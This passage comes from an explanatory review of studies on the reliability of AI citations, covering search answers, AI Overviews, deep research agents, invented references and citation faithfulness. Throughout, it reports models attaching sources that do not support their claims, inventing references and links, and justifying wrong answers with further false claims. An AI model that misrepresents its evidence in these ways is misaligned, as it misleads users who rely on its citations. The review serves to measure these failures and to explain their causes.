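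Each model may have been tested on fewer than the 130 queries the researchers describe. The share of queries for which a model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth (such as 83.3%, 96.7%, or 16.7% for Pixtral Large), which fits 30 or 60 queries per model but not 130. If there were 30, Pixtral Large's score would come from only five reports. The rankings of individual models are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern, in which nearly all the links worked but many of the facts failed verification. The LLM judge's verdicts also call for some caution, because the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of them to calibrate it but don't report how often they agreed.

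### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

As with the Colombian legal citations, most bad citations in biomedicine are to real sources. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) asked agents about unsolved research questions and let them search biomedical databases. Its audit covers 4,863 citations by three open-weight models from 2026: GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. It found that 0.7% had an identifier that didn't exist. Of those with real identifiers, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim.

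One answer about the safety of mRNA vaccines included the claim that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 remained at about 91%, but the PubMed ID it gave belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the answer named the correct trial, so the model had evidently got the information from somewhere and only the citation was wrong.

GLM-5.1 was both the judge and one of the models tested. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since it gave its own citations the worst score. When a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, assessed the citations, the overall failure rate dropped from 15.9% to 10.6%. People without medical expertise checked a small sample and flagged even fewer failures, but their agreement with the judges was only weak to moderate. The judges mostly read abstracts, which may have made little difference, since a check of 149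 citations against the full papers gave a failure rate of 16.1%.

These rates are low partly because partial support counted as a pass. The first judge found full support for 37.4% of the real citations and partial support for 46.7%. If the test required every detail to match, partial support would count as a failure and the failure rate would be nearly 63%, about four times as high.

Human authors also cite papers that don't support their claims. In 2015, Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 studies that checked citations in medical journal articles against their sources. About 25% of the citations contained an error and 12% a major one, typically a source that failed to support the claim or contradicted it. Their larger 2025 review found errors in about 17% of citations, around half of them major. Jeong's 10.6% to 15.9% is the closest comparison, since it also leaves out minor errors, and it is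 only slightly higher than the rate of major errors in journals. The comparison is rough because the agents were answering unsolved questions and language models did the checking. Still, human authors also have a failure rate of around 10%, whereas the 43% for health Overviews is far above the rates these reviews found.

### News answers

The largest test with human checkers is an older one, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collected in late May and early June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. That figure includes answers with no sources and references too vague to check, as well as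 claims that the cited source doesn't support.

Gemini accounts for much of the 31%. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the rate would have been about 18%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as news and attributed it to Radio France. Its link led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information in the answer.

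Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. This may have made the task harder than an ordinary search, since the assistant had to look for material from one organisation. The results may also be out of date. Between the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, and this one, the share of answers to the BBC with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. If assistants continued to improve at a similar pace, the 2025 figures would be a poor guide to their performance in late 2026.

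Another test from 2025, reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, checked whether assistants could find a source the researchers already knew. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search found each original within the first three results. The AI tools sometimes made up links or cited copies of the article on other sites, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones.

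### Why do the rates differ so much?

Nobody can rank these systems by their headline figures, because the tests differ in almost every respect. None of the researchers ran their checkers on another team's answers, so it's impossible to say exactly how much of a gap comes from the method and how much from the system. Changing the unit counted or how partial support is scored can each multiply the rate several times on the same data. Only Xu and colleagues counted contradictions separately, so the other rates don't show how often a source contradicts an answer. A high rate may come almost entirely from pages that don't address the claim.

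| Test and date of the systems | Unit counted | What counts as a pass | Text checked | Kind of query | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Claim | Any page cited in the Overview supports it, even in broad terms, and none conflicts | Whole pages, without social media | Trending US searches | 11.0%, including 4.1% contradicted |
| Webb: AI Overviews, February 2026 | Claim | The cited text supports it | Only the fragments that links point to | Difficult factual questions | 33% |
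| Same test | Correct answer | The cited text supports every claim | Same fragments | Same questions | 57% |
| Agnoli and colleagues: AI Overviews, September 2026 | Paragraph or bullet point | Pages cited for it support at least half of its factual sentences | Whole pages | Detailed health questions | 43% after correction, 53% before |
| Onweller and colleagues: 14 models, late 2024 to early 2026 | Sentence paired with a citation | The page supports the facts | Text fetched from the cited page | Research questions that need many sources | 23% to 76%, depending on the model |
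| Jeong: three open-weight models, 2026 | Citation to a real paper | The paper gives at least partial support | Mostly abstracts | Unsolved biomedical questions | 10.6% or 15.9%, depending on the judge |
| EBU and BBC: four free assistants, May–June 2025 | Whole answer | Journalists find no significant sourcing problem | Sources given in the answer, if any | News questions | 31% |
| Jergas and Baethge: human authors, reviews from 2015 and 2025 | Citation | The source supports the claim without error | Cited articles | Medical journal articles | About 25% and 17%, roughly half of them major |

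## What happens when an assistant names sources without searching?

Without search, an assistant writes its references from what it learned in training and consults no documents as it answers. Ordinary training also doesn't record which document contributed which fact. If a user asks when the Tarnwick footbridge opened, the model generates a date, then an author, title and year for the source, without looking anything up.

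The answer and the reference can therefore be wrong independently. The date may be right even though the book is invented or never mentions the bridge. A real book may also date the opening to 1934 instead, since a model can learn that a book exists without learning what it says about one bridge. Even if the reference is correct, the answer doesn't show whether the model learned the date from it.

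### How many of the references are invented?

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models to provide scholarly references in four fields without searching, then looked up all 69,557 references they gave in three databases. The share counted as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These figures exaggerate how much the models invented. A reference counted as real only if its title, authors and year scored at least 80 out of 100 when matched against a database record, and 58% of the failures scored between 65 and 79. When another model searched the web for 75 references in that range, it found that 71 were real. Counting the whole range as real lowers the overall failure rate from 42% to 17%, and the worst model's rate to 24%. Only 6% of the failures resembled no indexed paper. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references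 instead of making them up. That's plausible, but papers in the same field have similar titles, so an invented title will often resemble a real one by chance.

Asking for recent work makes the problem much worse. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) put 144 research questions to four models. With an ordinary prompt, they could confirm 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references and 23.5% of GPT-4o's in databases. When the prompt required papers from a recent span of years, those shares fell to 11.9% and 1.9%. Nearly all the references were still dated within that span, so they appeared to meet the request. The shares probably fell because recent papers appear rarely or never in training data. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

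Some invented references end up in published papers. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. It also cites a scan of 4,841 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, in which GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found 100 invented references in more than fifty papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each of those papers. According to *CiteAnchor* (2026), NeurIPS and another large conference, ICLR, used automated reference checks in 2026 and sent flagged references to human reviewers.

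### Can a model recognise its own invented references?

A model can often help expose a reference it has invented, if someone asks the right question. A model that has learned about a real paper should also have learned who wrote it. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had models suggest computer science titles, then asked the same model in three separate sessions who wrote each paper. For an invented title, "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one session gave Mark Braverman and three others, while another gave Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. Models often gave inconsistent authors for invented titles but named the authors accurately for real ones. Asking whether a paper exists is riskier, because a model may simply say yes, as it did for this survey.

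Repeating the original request also helps identify real references. In Naser's test, the databases confirmed 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs, but only 28.6% of those it gave once. They also confirmed 87.4% of the titles that two models suggested, but only 16.5% of those that only one model suggested. These checks probably work best for famous papers, because a real but obscure paper may come up only once. The real papers that models named had typically been cited hundreds of times, compared with 50 to 100 times for a typical paper in those fields. Even when repetition suggests that a paper exists, it doesn't show whether the paper supports the claim.

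In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), Chen, Quan and colleagues collected about 108,000 references from nine models and found that author names were wrong most often. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell correct details from incorrect ones in references by Qwen2.5-32B. The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a probe trained on one kind of detail, such as titles, was close to guessing on the others, so the model doesn't seem to have a single internal signal for an invented reference. The researchers got the activations by running finished references back through the model, so the results don't show that a warning was available before the model wrote the references.

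Chen and colleagues then switched off the neurons most associated with errors in each kind of detail. Accuracy rose by about six percentage points for titles and authors, barely changed for DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers), and fell for venues and years. Each figure comes from about 100 references, so a six-point gain means only about six more correct references. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, which is better evidence that these neurons contribute to the errors.

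In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that after giving a wrong answer, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often justified it with false claims. Yet when asked separately, they identified 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively. A model may likewise write a reference that it would reject if asked about it separately.

### Can training teach a model where it learned a fact?

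Developers could train a model to remember its sources along with their contents, but few have tried. Schreieder and colleagues surveyed approaches to citing from memory and found that 72% only tested language models without changing their design or training. An early attempt, *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), put an identifier in each training document and then taught the model to give the identifier with its answer. This worked when the training data also included variations of the text, but the documents were synthetic biographies, which are much simpler than real web pages.

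Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on Wikipedia, ordinary web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents, with titles as the identifiers. Their basic method, passive indexing, adds each document's title to the end of its text. Active indexing also gives the model synthetic questions and answers. Some name a document and ask about its contents, while others require the model to state facts and cite the right titles. This synthetic text was about seven times as long as the original documents.

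| Documents the questions draw on | Correct citations, passive indexing | Correct citations, active indexing | Correct citations, GPT-4.1 without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

The first two columns of results are for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model. GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about scientific papers but cited none of the correct papers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because the researchers restricted Qwen to a list of existing titles and couldn't do the same for GPT-4.1. Qwen therefore couldn't invent a source, but at least two-thirds of its citations were wrong.

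The fictional documents are the best test of whether a model can name where it learned something, because it couldn't have learned their contents elsewhere. In a separate experiment using only these documents, 46.7% of citations were correct. The figure was still 40% when many other titles looked like better matches for the answer, so the model wasn't just guessing from the titles. It also recalled titles better than it used them, naming the title 95% of the time when given a complete document but only 54% of the time when given a question and its own answer.

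A correct title in this test identifies where the fact came from, but the model has to recall that title, so it isn't a record of what influenced the answer. When a fact appears in thousands of documents, a model could name one that supports the claim even if that document contributed little to what the model learned.

### What does search fix?

Search can largely eliminate invented sources, but it leaves many claims without support. The main evidence comes from SourceCheckup, a Stanford test of medical answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an early version with 1,200 questions and five models. Only one model, a version of GPT-4, could search. The questions were based on the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate's articles for doctors and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.

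The test splits each answer into statements, and GPT-4 checks each one against the answer's sources, which makes over 40,000 pairs of statement and source. A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, and an answer is fully supported only if every statement passes. Doctors also reviewed hundreds of statements and their sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other, though this comparison favours GPT-4 because a consensus evens out individual doctors' mistakes.

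The four models without search often gave web addresses that didn't work. GPT-4 with search didn't have that problem, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The other models did worse, and only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported. Even with search, only 30% of GPT-4's answers to the Reddit questions, which are the closest to what patients ask, were fully supported.

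GPT-4 wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, but the source it cited concluded that the findings didn't support this assumption. GPT-4 also recommended a starting dose for a monophasic defibrillator, in which current flows one way, and cited a source that covered only biphasic ones, in which it flows both ways. Stanford HAI doesn't report how often sources contradicted the answer or how often they didn't cover its subject.

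Kevin Wu and colleagues tested seven models in the final study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They found that 50% to 90% of answers, depending on the model, weren't fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with search, about 30% of statements were unsupported. Models without search gave valid web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time.

Later evidence shows that some products with search invent web addresses, although Wu and colleagues concluded that models with search avoid this. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten systems with search. If a link failed to load, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classified the link as stale if there was a copy and as hallucinated if there wasn't.

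| System | Links | Failed to load | Failed to load and had no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues treat the last column as a lower bound on invented links, but it could also be too high, because the archive is incomplete and may have missed some pages that existed. The researchers also report that the two deep research agents together invented links more than twice as often as the other systems. Gemini's agent accounts for this difference, since OpenAI's agent had one of the lowest rates.

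Four OpenAI models with search, including GPT-4o, gave around 110 dead links in total, and none had an archived copy. The archive would probably have had some of them if they had been real pages that later disappeared, so the models may have been writing web addresses from memory even though they could search. Software that lets a model cite only pages it has opened would prevent this. Connecting the model to a database isn't enough. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that the model can still corrupt the details while processing the results.

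Rao and colleagues' remedy is a small program called urlhealth, which lets a model test its links and replace bad ones before it finishes an answer. On 435 questions, the share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the three larger models' links, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. Most of these pages did exist.

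urlhealth checks only whether a page exists, so a model could pass by swapping an invented link for a real page about something else. Models can misjudge real documents too. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The tools correctly identified all 18 articles that discuss it in depth. But of the 84 that mention it only in passing, they wrongly classified between 40% and 79% as discussing it in depth, even though they had the full text of every article.

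## Why does an answer depart from a source the model has read?

The best-studied reason a model contradicts a document in its input is that it learned something different in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. To create one, they first ask the model a question without any document, to find out what it learned in training. They then alter the relevant fact in a document, put the document in the model's input and ask again. If the model repeats its first answer, it has contradicted a passage that it certainly received. Tests on commercial search products can't establish that the model received the passage.

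### Memory against the document

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) ran this test on six models with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. It multiplied most numbers in the documents by factors from 0.1 to 10 and altered names to varying degrees, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface". One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It switched to 30 mg when the document gave the right dose, but it also accepted a false 45 mg. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg again.

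When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, the models adopted the document's error in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of cases. When the document was right and their own answer was wrong, they kept their answer in only 4% to 7% of cases.

Five of the six models were more likely to give an answer that matched neither the correct document nor their memory. This also happened with altered documents. Asked when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a House committee, GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory, but 1977 when given a document with the date 1987. So an answer that contradicts its source needn't come from memory, even when the model has a conflicting memory.

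Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones follow a lone document even more readily. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Before each question, the model saw a single sentence with a different, usually false answer. In a second version, the model answered from memory before seeing the sentence. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

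| Model | Followed the sentence | Followed it after first answering from memory | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

For the three closed models, the instruction mattered far more than anything else. A search assistant with hidden instructions to rely on its own judgment might therefore contradict pages it would otherwise have copied. How well a model knew the fact also mattered. After answering from memory, GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for 94.6% of obscure subjects but 71.0% of famous ones.

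These differences may explain why older studies disagreed. According to Jeripity Venkata, models in a 2021 study ignored the altered document about 47% of the time, while models in a 2024 study followed it about 96% of the time. The 2021 researchers swapped one name in an existing passage, which can leave details that no longer fit, while the 2024 researchers used newly written passages. This explanation is plausible, but the 2026 experiment didn't compare the two kinds of passage.

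A single invented sentence is also very different from a page of search results. And the models often had no correct answer in memory for the text to contradict, since they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document.

Facts that change may be harder to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to accept a conflicting document when the fact was disputed or had changed over time. This was a better predictor than the fact's popularity. Jeripity Venkata found the reverse, but the questions in that test were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film. Hulk Hogan's status changed when he died, and a model trained before then would have learned about him only as a living wrestler. This may explain why the Overview denied his death.

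A model's memory can also affect how well it reads a source without supplying the wrong answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. The questions about both versions required the same reasoning. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models did 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points worse with the invented version. Yet only 1% to 3% of their wrong answers were the answer from the original article.

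This result is good evidence against the idea that a model skips the document and repeats what it learned in training. But a passage about invented people does little to prompt a model to recall real ones, so the result is weaker evidence about pages on familiar subjects. When Tighidet and colleagues varied the share of details they replaced, accuracy fell as the share approached half, then partly recovered as it rose to 100%. A mixture of familiar names and unfamiliar facts seems to be harder than a wholly unfamiliar text.

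LLM judges may have the same problem. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that a judge's parametric knowledge may bias its verdicts, so a judge might approve a citation because the claim matches that knowledge, regardless of what the cited page contains.

### Sources that disagree

Sometimes an answer contradicts one source because it agrees with another. In Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, this accounts for about a third of the contradicted claims.

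Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 queries that were likely to turn up disagreement and had experts compare the search results, about nine per query. For 182 queries, the pages gave incompatible answers. Of these, opinions or research findings differed in 115, some pages were out of date in 62, and at least one page was probably wrong or misleading in 5. Because the researchers chose the queries this way, these proportions don't show how often ordinary searches turn up disagreement.

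When sources disagree, the right response depends on the kind of conflict. Pages on how many countries recognise same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were written. An assistant should use the latest number, and if it also cites an older page, its answer will be correct even though it contradicts a cited source. It should report the disagreement when sources differ on whether fasting helps people with diabetes. Cattan and colleagues found that models' answers were generally accurate and grounded in the sources but often didn't suit the kind of conflict. Prompting the models to reason about the conflict first helped substantially.

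*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses the label "conflict_missed" for an agent that blends conflicting sources into one conclusion without qualification. The side the agent reports may depend on its training. Earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata reviews found that when passages conflict, models prefer the one that matches what they already learned.

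Some apparent disagreements come from reading only part of a source. Google's snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. In the full articles, the dates referred to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car. A model that receives only the snippets could easily attach one event's date to another, and the cited page would then contradict the answer.

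### A right answer with the wrong citation

A model can also read its sources correctly and then cite the wrong ones. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) separates two problems that most studies count together. A response failure occurs when no combination of the documents supports the answer, so no citation could fix it. A citation failure occurs when the documents do support the answer, but the model doesn't cite all of the evidence.

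One example is a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. An answer of 1960 is a response failure. An answer of 28 March 2004 that cites only the document about the coup is a citation failure, because a reader also needs the document that identifies Kinshasa as the capital.

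To measure citation failures alone, Buchmann and Gurevych gave 18 models questions with known answers, each with about 20 documents. They already knew which documents contained the evidence, so they didn't need an LLM judge. For the questions each model answered correctly, they calculated what share of those evidence documents it cited.

When one document was enough, GPT-5.2 cited it every time. When the answer required a chain of two to four facts from Wikipedia, it cited 87.0% of the necessary documents. Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from over 98% to 49.1%. The models tended to cite too few documents in these harder cases. One possible reason is that a model can supply some facts in the chain, such as the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, without looking them up, so it never connects those steps with a document.

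GPT-5.2 answered 68.6% of the chained questions correctly. Based on the published scores, a little under half of the evidence it failed to cite belonged to questions it got right. A study that counted every missing citation as a wrong answer would therefore greatly exaggerate how often the model misread its sources.

In most citation failures, the cited page doesn't address the claim or only partly supports it. These failures can look worse than they are, as with the answer about mRNA vaccines that linked to an ophthalmology study. They are less likely to explain a page that contradicts the answer, unless the model happens to cite a page on the same subject with a different figure.

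### Does finding the right evidence help?

A model can have the evidence in its input and still not cite sources any better, so improving search may not be enough. Two studies from 2026 address this, and the simpler one is more convincing.

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, split 4,500 medical and general questions into about 35,000 smaller ones, called facets. Three models answered each facet in three ways: using only the retrieved passages, using the passages and their own knowledge, and using no passages. Elchafei and colleagues then compared the three answers to sort each facet into one of five categories.

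Elchafei and colleagues labelled a facet "overridden" if the model failed when restricted to the passages but succeeded when it could use its own knowledge. They gave this label to 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the general ones. "Evidence failure", meaning that the search found nothing relevant, accounted for only 7.0% and 5.8%. They conclude that models often ignore good evidence, and that this is a bigger problem than failing to find it. The passages did help with about 38% of the facets in each set, where the model was wrong without them and right when it relied on them.

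But "overridden" doesn't mean that a passage contradicted the answer, or even contained the answer. One facet asked which Oklahoma player played in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game. The model gave no answer when restricted to the passages, but named Billy Vessels when it could use its own knowledge. The search had rated one passage as highly relevant, but an NLI model found no passage that supported the answer. The passages may not have named the player, in which case the model didn't ignore anything.

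The results for individual models raise the same doubt. All three models used the same search method, so they should have had similar rates of "evidence failure". On the medical questions, the rate was 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama-3-8B. The labels seem to depend more on how each model responds to the instructions than on what the search found.

Retrieved passages can also lead a model away from a correct answer. When asked about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" without any passages but "Bosnian" with them. Overall, the models gave worse answers to about 30% of questions when they combined passages with their own knowledge.

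In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) tested the effect of good evidence more directly. Four models answered 500 biomedical questions using PubMed abstracts, which they cited as they wrote. With three or five abstracts per question, only 27% to 41% of the citations supported their sentence, and the rate fell further with up to 15 abstracts. The researchers then replaced the search results with the benchmark's gold-standard documents, which were already known to be relevant. The answers improved, but the share of supported sentences hardly rose.

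An NLI model made these judgments, and such models are often wrong, so the 27% to 41% figures may be too low. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable because the same model judged both. Since the answers improved, the models being tested must have been using the documents. Their citations still didn't reflect this, which fits Buchmann and Gurevych's distinction between reading a source correctly and citing it correctly.

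### Does more searching make citations worse?

In the one experiment that varied how much agents searched, their citations became much less reliable. Onweller and colleagues limited two deep research agents to between 2 and 150 tool calls (such as running a search) and checked how many of their citations supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
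| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude's by 22. More than 92% of the links worked at every depth, and more than 92% of the pages were relevant, but the agents cited the pages for more and more claims they didn't support.

Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, where an agent that reads more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from where. That would also fit the decline with more abstracts in *VERICITE*, and Wu and colleagues found that adding four documents led to more answers that matched neither the document nor the model's memory. But an agent that searches more may also write a different report, with more precise claims that are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

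The researchers also don't report how many citations each score is based on. Claude's scores at 10, 50 and 70 calls are all consistent with totals of fewer than 50 citations, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be chance. GPT-5.4's initial drop is harder to dismiss as chance, since its score stayed below 46% at every later depth.

### Which part of the system loses the citation?

In a deep research agent, any of several cooperating models may introduce the error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. All three have roughly the same structure, in which a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher model writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

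At each stage, a model can make one of four errors:

| Error | What the model did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something that its input didn't fully support | An orchestrator invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that doesn't contain it |
| Uncited input reliance | Used information that came without a citation | A sentence on interpreting financial models relied on a note with no source, but the report linked it to a journal article |
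| Uncited output | Used cited information and dropped the citation | An orchestrator paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter without citing it |
| Insufficient citations | Cited only some of the sources it used | A sentence put PwC's $1 billion AI investment at about 0.5% of annual fee income, but the cited press release lacks the percentage, which came from other pages |

The tracing starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, looks for passages in the orchestrator's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination. If they do, the judge removes the passages that have no citation, checks whether the rest still fully support the sentence, and then checks whether the orchestrator carried over the necessary citations. If the orchestrator passes these checks, the method moves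 back to the models that wrote the supporting passages and repeats the process until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

People classified 50 sentences in the same way, and the method agreed with their final verdict on 76% of them. That is respectable for a task that people also disagree on, but about one in four of the method's verdicts may be wrong.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to reports on 20 research questions.

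| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors were in the citations. The orchestrator had supporting information but lost the record of its source, or it used notes that had no source. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit's errors were mostly invented content. It runs every stage on a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two use stronger models for the orchestrator. This suggests that weaker models invent more, although the same system wasn't tested with different models.

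The orchestrator's share of the errors partly reflects how the method attributes them. The method checks the models in reverse order and stops at the first one that made an error, so it attributes the error to the last model that made one. In AI-Q, the researcher model made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. If both made an error in the same sentence, the method would attribute it only to the orchestrator. Many of the researcher model's mistakes may also never have reached the final report.

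Models made far fewer mistakes when they summarized one page at a time. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had errors in 0.9% of the sampled sentences. AI-Q's summaries, which each covered several search results, had errors in 62.0%.

Based on these findings, Hirsch and colleagues made two separate changes to AI-Q. The first gave the orchestrator original snippets from the cited pages instead of the researcher model's notes. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt instructing it not to use information without citations.

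On 50 questions, the snippets and the new instruction each raised citation recall by about five percentage points, from 64.5% to just under 70%. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the new instruction. The reports' overall quality scores barely changed. Each recall score has a standard error of three to four points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The larger rise in precision with the snippets is somewhat stronger evidence that the notes were part of the problem.

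## Does the model use the source it cites?

A source can support an answer even if the model didn't use it, so researchers change what the model reads and check whether its answer or citation changes. In most of these experiments, the documents affect the answers, but the citations don't reliably show which documents did.

### What makes a citation faithful?

The usual definition comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 preprint. A citation of document *a* for claim *c* is faithful if:

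1. *a* is among the documents that the system retrieved and gave the model,
2. *a* supports *c*, and
3. *a* had a causal effect on *c*.

The first requirement rules out a page that a separate search attached after the model finished writing. The second is citation correctness. The third is the difficult one, partly because the definition sets no minimum size for the effect. A model might already assign a high probability to the Tarnwick footbridge having opened in May 1932, and reading a page that gives the same date might raise that probability only slightly.

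Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is abstract, so they add two conditions that any faithful citation should meet:

- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either make a different statement or arrive at the same one differently, for example from another document or from memory.
- If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

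Meeting both conditions doesn't prove that a citation is faithful. The condition about altered information is also hard to test from outside the model. Suppose a researcher changes the date on the Tarnwick page to 1934 and the model still writes 1932. The model may never have used the page, or it may have used the original page and switched to memory only when the new date looked wrong. Wallat and colleagues therefore tested the condition about irrelevant documents.

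### The planting test

They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers on Wikipedia, and the model received five short passages for each. The test goes as follows:

1. The model answers a question and cites its sources. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered Carl Weathers and cited two passages.
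2. The researchers copy the cited words, here "Carl Weathers", to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for them. In this case they chose a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
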